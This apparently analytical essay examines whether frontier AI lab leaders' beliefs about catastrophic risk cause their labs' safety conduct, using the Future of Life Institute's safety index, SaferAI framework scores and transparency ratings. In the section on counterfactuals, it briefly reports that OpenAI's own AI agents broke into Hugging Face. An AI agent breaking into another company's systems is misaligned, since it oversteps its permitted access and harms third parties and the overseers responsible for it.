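# How to tell whether AI lab leaders' beliefs cause their companies' safety conduct

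## What has to be shown, and why ranking the labs does not show it

A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies differ a good deal in their safety conduct, which means what they do to find, limit and report serious risks from their models. For example, they differ in whether they let outsiders test a model before release and whether anyone inside the company can stop a launch. Some of their leaders see a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, while others think such talk is a distraction. The leaders also disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe if AI one day replaced humanity.

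The leaders' beliefs may explain their companies' conduct. But comparing a ranking of labs by safety with a ranking of leaders by worry does not show that they do, because the rankings could look much the same whether or not the beliefs mattered.

### The companies and the people who run them

A scorecard is a published rating that compares labs on a fixed list of safety criteria. One example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators such as outside testing before release. The institute gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F. The table follows the order of the scores.

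| Company | Who runs it | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive; Sundar Pichai runs the parent company, Google | June 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang heads AI | June 2026; November 2026 for Wang |
| Z.ai | Peng Zhang, chief executive | June 2026 |
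| Alibaba Cloud | No leader named in the index | – |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk, chief executive | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, chief executive | June 2026 |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, chief executive | June 2026 |

The June dates come from the institute's evidence. The later dates for Amodei and Wang come from an AFP report in Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând la liberul*, and those for Altman come from TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). xAI's new name appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index but no AI firm earns above*.

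Leader belief means what the person or people who control a lab think about catastrophic AI risk and about AI replacing humans. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whose belief that is. Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, while Pichai told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. To assign Google DeepMind a single value, a researcher has to find out which of them decides when a model ships. For Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, there is little basis for assigning a value at all. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Alibaba Cloud's leadership rarely discusses extreme risk in public, and that DeepSeek's Liang seldom speaks in public on any subject.

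Lab leaders' beliefs about AI risk vary widely. Amodei, at the fearful end, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. Zuckerberg sounded closer to indifferent in 2024, when he described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", while Meta concentrated on more immediate ones. Mensch goes further and calls many warnings about extreme risk distraction tactics.

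None of the leaders whose statements the institute collected says outright that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. Musk has said that AI will be in charge in the long term, but this forecast doesn't show whether he welcomes that outcome. The subject became a public quarrel in November 2026. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humanity to give up its free will to AI, and Wang wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, as Antena 3 reported.

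"Concern" about a takeover has two parts: how likely a leader thinks it is and how bad he thinks it would be. If he thinks a takeover is impossible, or expects one but does not mind, he has equally little reason for caution.

### The same lab under another leader

The claim that a leader's beliefs cause a lab's safety conduct means that the same lab, in the same market and under the same law, would have behaved differently under a leader with other beliefs. Philosophers and statisticians call this a counterfactual claim because it is about something that did not happen.

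According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI published an essay on 30 November 2026 describing a pause in September, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so that it could do safety and security work, at what it called a real competitive cost. In the same essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. That belief could explain the pause, but so could an incident over the summer, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A chief executive who was not worried about human extinction might well have paused after that, for fear of lawsuits or another break-in. If that was the reason, the pause was careful conduct but very weak evidence about belief.

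A bit of notation makes the trouble with rankings exact. Write S(lab, belief) for the safety conduct that a lab would show if its leader held a given belief. Then the difference between the top and the bottom of the index splits into two parts:

S(Anthropic, worried) − S(Mistral, unworried)
= [S(Anthropic, worried) − S(Anthropic, unworried)]
+ [S(Anthropic, unworried) − S(Mistral, unworried)]

The first bracket is the effect of belief at Anthropic. The second is the difference that would have remained between the two companies if neither leader had worried. A ranking gives only the left-hand side, the total gap between the companies. Nobody has observed Anthropic under an unworried leader, so either bracket could account for the whole gap.

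Mistral's case suggests that the second bracket is not zero. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can alter and run the models themselves. One of the institute's indicators covers protections that stop customers from removing safety features through further training. Any company that publishes its weights will find those protections hard to provide, whoever is in charge. Mistral made a similar point in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, objecting that the index penalizes open models.

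The counterfactual also needs a date. If someone unworried about AI risk had founded the company instead, its staff, investors and internal rules might all have been different. A similarly unworried person who replaced the founder today would inherit all of those, so conduct might hardly change for a year. Both comparisons are reasonable ways to define the influence of belief, but they can give very different answers. A real successor would also differ from the founder in traits other than beliefs, such as a talent for raising money.

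### Six terms and a restaurant

A restaurant kitchen can illustrate the other terms. *Leader belief* is what the head chef really thinks about food poisoning, which may differ from the hygiene notice by the door. *Safety conduct* is whether somebody checks the fridge temperature every night.

A *confounder* influences both belief and conduct, so the two move together even if neither causes the other. Suppose a rich owner hires a chef from a strict cookery school and also buys an excellent fridge. The school taught the chef to worry, but the food is safe because of the fridge. A *mediator* is a step through which belief affects conduct. If the worried chef hires a careful assistant who checks the fridge, the assistant is the mediator. At a lab, the mediator might be a safety team.

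The distinction matters because a researcher should control for confounders but not for mediators. Comparing only labs with equally large safety teams, for example, would exclude one of the main ways a leader's concern could have affected safety conduct.

*Reverse causation* occurs when the company's position shapes what the leader believes or says. For example, a restaurant kitchen earns a good hygiene rating, customers like it, and the chef starts to talk about hygiene in every interview and eventually comes to believe it matters.

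*Selection* is distortion that arises because only some people found companies, and only some of them keep control. The institute mainly chose companies for its index that have deployed the most capable models and still invest in new ones. A leader frightened enough to stop building such models would take his company off the list, so a study of the companies in the index would miss him.

### Three claims that people run together

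"Concerned leaders run safer labs" is a statement about correlation. To support it, a researcher has to measure concern and conduct separately at each lab, then check whether they rise together. The result depends largely on how the researcher measures concern. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement, and their companies hold the top three places, which looks like a perfect match. Musk did not sign it, according to the institute's list, and xAI received an F, but he had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" as early as 2014. A stricter statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Of the nine chief executives, only Peng Zhang signed it, and his company scored a D-.

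A correlation between leaders' concern and their labs' safety cannot settle whether the concern makes the labs safer. That requires evidence of how the same lab would have acted under a leader with different beliefs. Such evidence could come from a lab that changed leaders while its market and legal duties stayed the same, or from a leader whose beliefs changed before the company's practice did. It could also come from records of a single decision, if they are detailed enough to distinguish the leader's own reasons from the pressure on the leader.

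The claim that concern matters more than competition compares two causes, and it can be false even if leaders' beliefs do affect their companies' safety conduct. Altman's remark in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace is about which should matter more. To learn which does, a researcher has to estimate both effects on the same scale and say how large a change in each is being compared. For example, a move from Mensch's views to Amodei's is a big change in belief, while the arrival of one more rival may be a small change in competition.

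A ranking is especially bad evidence about pressures that affect every lab, because they can change how all the labs behave while barely changing their order. Competition may be one such pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Their leaders hold quite different views of the danger, so a common pressure seems to be acting on all four. It could be strong and still barely alter their order in the index. Belief may still have an effect, since a worried leader may have given up less than an unworried one would have in the same position.

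### From belief to score

The whole problem fits into a diagram with seven labels. The main line runs from left to right:

belief → conduct → disclosure → score

Each arrow means "influences", and the first is the one in dispute. Three other factors belong in the diagram. Company position (size, money, products, place in the race) influences both belief and conduct. Competition influences conduct and company position. Law influences conduct and disclosure, since it can require a company to take a precaution and to report it.

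Another arrow runs directly from belief to score through the leader's public statements, because the index's indicators include whether leaders acknowledge catastrophic risk and talk about it. This indicator would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade if the experts had weighted all indicators in a domain equally, but they chose their own weights. In its advice to Mistral on existential safety, the Future of Life Institute also mentions the leadership's habit of playing down the risk, so the statements may count in more than one place. A further arrow runs back from score to conduct. The institute wants the index to create reputational pressure on companies, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions.

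Four obstacles follow from the diagram. One is disclosure bias, which arises because the score depends on what labs disclose, so a lab can gain or lose marks for what it publishes rather than for what it does. The institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered its survey take the first five places, and the four that did not answer take the last four. Careful labs may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise the grade, and the ranking fits both explanations.

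Causation may also run from a company's position to its leader's beliefs. Leaders often hold, or at least profess, beliefs that suit their companies, and they accuse each other of this. Mensch has argued that some large companies use exaggerated fears of extinction to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller rivals such as his own. In Ekonomist's *İnsanlık özgür iradesini yapay zekaya mı bırakacak*, Amodei accuses some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage while their products stay the same. Both could be right. Such slogans are easy to adopt. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promises that powerful systems will remain under human control, but nearly every leader would endorse that promise, so it can't explain why their companies behave differently.

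The third obstacle is that conduct has causes other than leaders' beliefs, most clearly the law. Chinese rules require security assessments before certain AI services launch, with fines that can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. The Future of Life Institute judged that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent safety leadership. To that extent, a new chief executive with different beliefs would not change the ratings.

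The last obstacle is that there are only nine labs. With hundreds, a researcher could compare worried and unworried leaders at companies of the same size, under the same law and with the same kind of product. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so comparing it with the other labs can't separate the effect of Mensch's beliefs from the effects of where his company is and how it releases its models.

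## Using the published safety scorecards

With only nine labs to compare, a researcher needs a good measure of safety conduct. Published scorecards are the obvious place to start, because they cover the main companies and experts have already read the documents. They sort the labs into rough tiers fairly well but are much less useful for distinguishing labs with similar scores. The best-known scorecard also includes marks for what leaders say about extreme risk, so a correlation between its scores and leaders' beliefs could partly reflect those marks rather than the labs' conduct.

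The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on a broad range of practices. SaferAI, a French AI risk management nonprofit, grades safety frameworks, the policies labs publish on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. In AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman rated how leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions another possible scorecard, an April 2026 UC Berkeley assessment of risk management at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

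### From 37 indicators to one score

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather the evidence, and outside experts assign the grades. For the July 2026 edition, the staff searched company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent every company a survey about matters companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

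| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The content of the lab's published policy |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans |
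| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical specifications, voluntary pledges, incident reports, public messaging |

For each domain they graded, the expert reviewers read all the evidence and gave each company a single letter, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. They did not grade the 37 indicators individually. Not all of the seven reviewers graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American college scale, where an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

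Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one of the four governance indicators would count two and a half times as much as one of the ten on information sharing.

The next table gives the letter for each domain, the average that those letters produce, and the score that the institute published.

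| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Average of letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
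| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The last two columns don't match. Anthropic's letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. Rounding probably explains the difference, since the institute averaged the exact domain scores and each letter grade covers a range of scores.

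Ordinary rounding would produce errors in both directions, but the overall scores calculated from the letters are too low for all nine companies. If the institute had rounded every domain score to the nearest letter, Meta's six domain scores could total at most 7.55, for an overall score of 1.26. Its published score is 1.32. So the institute seems to have rounded down, and a domain score of 1.69 would still appear as a D+.

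Some of the headlines depend on how scores are rounded to letter grades. The Future of Life Institute reported that no company scored above a C+, and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. OpenAI has two overall grades in the same document, a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text, because its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Researchers should use the numerical scores instead of the letters wherever possible.

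An F is the least informative grade because it covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. If each F meant zero, its average would be 0.12, but it scored 0.33, so the reviewers must have given it some credit in the domains it failed.

The scores are also imprecise. They summarize the judgment of at most seven people, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can calculate a margin of error. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given a company a C instead of a D, the company's overall score would be 0.04 higher. That is four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so the order of those two isn't meaningful. The gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta is more meaningful, because reviewers would have to change many grades to close it.

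The scores also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, so anyone using the July 2026 figures should first check for a newer edition.

### SaferAI's marks for written commitments

SaferAI's researchers chose a narrower subject and a more explicit method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They considered only the frameworks and excluded other material, such as research papers and companies' reports about individual models. SaferAI had also released results on 65 criteria in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*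 (2025) reported that even Anthropic was far from having strong practices.

For each criterion a company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the matter, and 100 means the company meets the highest standard possible. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A company scores higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider". One researcher marked the criteria on identifying, analyzing and treating risks, another marked those on governance, and two colleagues checked all the marks for consistency.

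The criteria carry different weights, but each of those four groups counts for a quarter of the total. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analyzing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance. Its total of 34 percent was the highest, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42, an Emirati company, with 24. The median company scored 18 percent and the lowest, Cohere, scored 8. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

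They also calculated that a company matching the best mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. For example, it would copy Anthropic's arrangements for an executive in charge of risk, which earned 75 percent on a criterion where the median company got zero.

A typical company could triple its score, to about 54 percent, by making commitments that at least one rival has already made. That gap leaves room for leaders' beliefs to affect safety conduct. It is widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75 percent and the median is 20. Management can decide to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But the low scores don't show whether leaders' beliefs or something else kept companies from making these commitments.

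A framework shows only what a company has promised to do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. They also note that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A leader who worries about AI risk, but whose lawyers worry about liability, might therefore publish a vaguer framework and get a lower score.

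The study is also somewhat dated, because it covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Those updated ratings are the ones to compare with the July index.

### How far the scorecards agree

Five companies appear both in the index and in the SaferAI study.

| Company | Index score | Index rank | Framework score | Framework rank |
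|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The usual formula takes the difference d between each company's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares:

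rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is 5. Google DeepMind and Meta each differ by one place and the other three don't differ, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

The two scorecards aren't independent, which makes their agreement less impressive, since some of it could come from shared material. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's underlying evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. For part of its Existential Safety domain, it relied on Stein-Perlman's list of published safety research from AI Lab Watch.

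Without those two domains, the letter grades in the index's other four average 2.83 for Anthropic, 2.25 for OpenAI, 2.18 for Google DeepMind, 1.15 for Meta and 0.43 for xAI. The order of the five is the same, so the correlation with SaferAI's ranking is still 0.9, and the borrowed indicators didn't produce the agreement. The two rankings still aren't fully independent, because both groups relied heavily on what companies publish and would make the same mistake about a lab that publishes misleading documents.

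The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind affects only one of the ten pairs, but that pair is important here because Hassabis publicly sounds far more worried about extreme risk than Zuckerberg does. The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, which fits the claim that concerned leaders run safer labs. The SaferAI study puts Meta a point ahead, which counts against that claim. A researcher could therefore get either result from this pair, depending on which scorecard they chose.

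Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's higher score to its framework's more explicit commitments on modeling how a disaster could unfold and on monitoring models after release. They say Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, such as a promise that something "may be updated if deemed necessary". They contrast their result with AI Lab Watch, where Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. They attribute the difference to scope, since other assessments also cover safety research and reports on individual models. Google DeepMind publishes a good deal of safety research, which could not raise its score in a study of frameworks alone.

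A one-point lead is also very small on SaferAI's scale. Raising the mark on one of its 65 criteria from 25 to 50 percent adds about 0.4 points to the total, if that criterion has average weight. Two or three such changes would put Google DeepMind level with Meta. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between those two marks isn't always sharp.

Investors have had this problem for much longer with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Rating agencies often disagree about the same company. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found an average correlation of only 0.54. Differences in measurement, where agencies assess the same thing with different indicators, accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement. Differences in scope, where one agency considers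 something that another leaves out, accounted for 38 percent, and differences in the weights given to each category accounted for 6 percent.

The AI scorecards diverge in similar ways. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both gave Google DeepMind 20 percent, but they scored Meta differently, largely because of scope, and so disagree about which company ranks higher. Measurement may explain why the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-, although they used SaferAI's indicators. But the reviewers also read newer versions of the frameworks, which both companies had revised in April 2026. These two explanations are hard to separate unless the same people mark both versions.

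The ranking at the top of the index barely depends on how the six domains are weighted. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is always better than Meta's, so no choice of weights can reverse that order if the calculation uses letter grades. If it uses the exact scores, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic, but only if Risk Assessment, where the institute reports that OpenAI leads, counted for more than half of the total.

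Changing the domain weights can change the order of the lower-ranked companies. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both have a C- for Current Harms, while Meta has a D-. If that domain counted for two fifths of the total, Alibaba Cloud's letter grades would give it a slightly higher score than Meta.

It is sensible to treat Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a leading group, with Meta some way behind and the other five lower still, but to put less trust in the exact order within the leading group. All three have a C+ in Risk Assessment, where the Future of Life Institute asks reviewers to judge the tests that companies carried out and to disregard promises, so those grades give no sign that Amodei's greater fear makes Anthropic safer than OpenAI. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, current harms and information sharing.

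### Marks for a leader's warnings

Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing cover leaders' professed views. For one, the Future of Life Institute looks at how often, specifically and prominently a company and its leaders talk about catastrophic risk. The reviewers read Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, Musk's warning to a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and Mensch's description of the pursuit of human-level AI as a "pseudo-religious endeavor". The other indicator is endorsement of the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which Z.ai's Peng Zhang signed.

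A researcher measuring leader belief would use much the same quotations and signatures. Each would then count twice, as evidence that the leader is worried and, through the index, as evidence that the lab is safe. If nine labs behaved identically and their leaders differed only in how much they warned the public, the labs whose leaders warned most would score highest. The researcher would find a perfect correlation between belief and safety, although no leader's belief had changed anything a lab did to its models.

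How much this distorts the real index depends on how much weight the reviewers gave to such statements. A simple model gives an idea of the size. Call the share of the score that comes from leaders' warnings w, and suppose the rest comes from conduct:

score = (1 − w) × conduct + w × warnings

Suppose also that conduct and warnings are completely unrelated, and that labs vary equally on both. The correlation between score and warnings should then be zero, but the way the score is built makes it

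w ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)²)

If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, the two about leaders' views would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, and the false correlation would be 0.03. If warnings decided the whole Information Sharing grade, their share of the score, w, would be a sixth and the correlation would be 0.20. If they decided the Existential Safety grade as well, the correlation would be 0.45.

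The true share is probably larger than a thirtieth. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a description of each letter grade, and in this domain every description mentions public messaging or advocacy. To earn an A, a company also has to advocate stronger safety standards in public and to legislators. A company deserves a D if its messaging "downplays risks or discourages stronger oversight". A reviewer who followed that guidance could mark down a company with excellent technical disclosure because its chief executive thinks the danger is exaggerated.

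When two companies' totals are close, even a small share of the score can decide which ranks higher. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall, a gap that a difference of 0.06 in one domain would produce. Zhang's signature might be the whole reason Z.ai is fifth, though Z.ai also gained credit in the same domain for answering the institute's survey. With equal weights, moving both indicators from an F to an A+ would raise a company's total by 0.14, far less than the gap of 2.33 between Anthropic and Mistral.

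The Future of Life Institute rewards warnings because lab leaders know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and the public can prepare better when leaders speak openly. That makes sense in an index meant to inform the public and press companies to improve. It is a poor fit for a study of whether beliefs cause conduct, because what leaders say can differ from what their companies do. The institute itself concluded that leaders' messaging at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from the companies' actions, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

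The simplest fix is to drop the two domains where leaders' views are most likely to have affected the grade, Information Sharing and Existential Safety. The letter grades in the other four average 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.15 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind and 1.25 for Meta, so the top four keep their order. Rounding can't account for this result, because the published totals limit how far the exact scores can differ from the letters. OpenAI's exact average over the four domains must be at least about 2.24, and Google DeepMind's can be at most 2.10.

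Below them, Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, but this may only be an effect of rounding, because Alibaba Cloud is also ahead when the calculation uses the letter grades for all six domains. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral stay where they were. A stricter researcher could also drop Safety Frameworks, because a framework records what a lab promises. The top four would still keep the same order, with averages of 2.67, 2.10, 2.00 and 1.10.

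So the ranking of the leading labs doesn't depend on giving their leaders credit for expressing concern. But leaders' statements could still influence the scores in the remaining domains, because the Future of Life Institute gave every reviewer the complete evidence for all six. A reviewer who had just read Amodei's warnings might score Anthropic's whistleblowing policy more generously, perhaps without noticing. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found a similar effect in ESG ratings, where an agency's overall view of a company influenced the marks it gave in particular categories.

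An experiment could measure how much leaders' statements about extreme risk affect their companies' safety grades. A researcher would delete those statements from the published grading sheets and ask a group of new reviewers to grade the companies from what remained. A similar group would grade from the complete sheets. If the labs with worried leaders got higher grades from the second group, the difference would show how much the statements had raised their grades. The experiment might underestimate the effect, because the new reviewers would probably recognize the companies and may already know what Musk or Amodei thinks.

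### A scorecard from a campaigning organization

Critics of the index could also object more broadly that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for AI regulation. Of the ten indicators under Information Sharing, one gives credit for endorsing the institute's own statement against superintelligence, another gives credit for answering its survey, and a third covers how a company engages with proposed safety laws. A chief executive who sincerely believes that a particular bill would do more harm than good could therefore lower his company's grade by lobbying against it, however well the company tests its models.

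Some of what the reviewers grade is also a matter of political or moral judgment. For example, they criticized companies for working with the armed forces. eWeek notes that this is the panel's assessment and isn't evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. Someone who thinks democracies need AI weapons would grade the same facts differently.

The Future of Life Institute replies that seven reviewers do the grading, not the institute itself. It says it chose them for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest. They include professors of machine learning, the head of an AI governance program at Oxford and the director of an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute also published the evidence the reviewers saw, including the companies' own survey answers, so anyone who thinks a grade is unfair can check what it was based on.

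This is a good answer to the charge that the institute fixed the results, but a weaker one to the charge of bias, because the institute selected the indicators, the evidence and the panel. Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, who calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's website, initiated the statement on extinction. He may well grade the companies impartially, but the individual grades are confidential, so nobody can check whether he was kinder than the other reviewers to the labs whose leaders signed it.

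Reviewer bias would mislead us about the role of leaders' beliefs only if the panel favored companies with worried leaders, because that would create a correlation between belief and score even if beliefs had no effect on conduct. Being too harsh on every company would lower all the scores without changing their order. The grades don't look like crude favoritism toward worried leaders. Meta, under the less worried Zuckerberg, scored higher than Musk's and Zhang's companies, although both leaders have warned about AI's dangers. The reviewers were also hard on Anthropic, and one wrote that its retreat from earlier commitments had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

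A milder bias is still possible, and the SaferAI study is the best available check on it. The study isn't neutral, since people who work at a risk management nonprofit presumably think the risks are serious, but its scoring is far more open to inspection. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for each of the 780 marks, with quotations from the framework. Anyone who suspects that Anthropic got its 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk because the scorers were sympathetic can read the passage and mark it again.

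## Separating what labs do from what they disclose

Anyone can check whether SaferAI's scorers read a company's framework fairly, but even fair scorers can't tell from it what the company left out. This disclosure bias can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two labs.

### How the more careful lab can score lower

Suppose a scorecard lists 100 good practices, and scorers give a point for each one they can find in public documents. Then:

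expected score = share of good practices followed × share of those disclosed × 100

Lab A follows 60 percent of the practices and discloses 90 percent of those, so its expected score is 54 points. Lab B follows 80 percent but discloses only half of those, so its expected score is 40. Lab B is more careful but scores 14 points lower. To outscore Lab A without changing its practices, Lab B would have to disclose more than 67.5 percent of them.

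If labs tell the truth, the score is the minimum number of practices they follow. Lab B follows at least 40, and outsiders can't rule out that it follows all 100. If a lab claims practices it doesn't follow, even that minimum is unreliable.

### When companies wrote their own reports

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much a score can change when companies disclose more. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that developers build products on. The index has 100 yes/no indicators of what a company makes public, from its training data to how it enforces its rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three editions.

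For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and the ten companies averaged 37 points. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. Several clarified, for example, that they used no human labor to create training data, which they could do without changing their practices.

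In 2025 the average fell to about 41, but the drop doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because the researchers had changed the test. They wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and added Chinese companies. Some of the fall was real, since OpenAI had named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

In the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public sources. The company-written reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25.

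That gap has two likely causes. Companies that write their own reports can reveal things no outsider would find, and they may also already be more open. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something anyone can look up, such as terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six and the others 3.5, a lead of about 31 percent. If the same lead held for all 100 indicators, the company-written reports would have averaged about 33 points. Their actual average was 21 points higher, and the reporting method would account for that difference. Six indicators are too few for a firm estimate, but the method seems to matter a great deal.

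Eight of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's safety index also have transparency scores.

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Who wrote the report | Safety score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | 2.66 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 41 | Company | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | Company | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | 0.87 |
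| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers | 0.65 |

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic and Meta two different scores each, and the table uses the ones that fit the average the paper reports. The separate scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba follow from the pair's average of 29 and the researchers' comparison of their answers.

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.79, so much of the safety ranking could have been predicted from how open these companies were about data, computing power, users and the like. Some of this correlation is built in, because roughly a quarter of the transparency indicators concern risks, safeguards or oversight. The rest could mean that open companies are also careful, or that the safety graders were partly measuring openness. DeepSeek is the main exception, as it publishes a fair amount about its models but did badly on safety.

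### Counting silence as a broken promise

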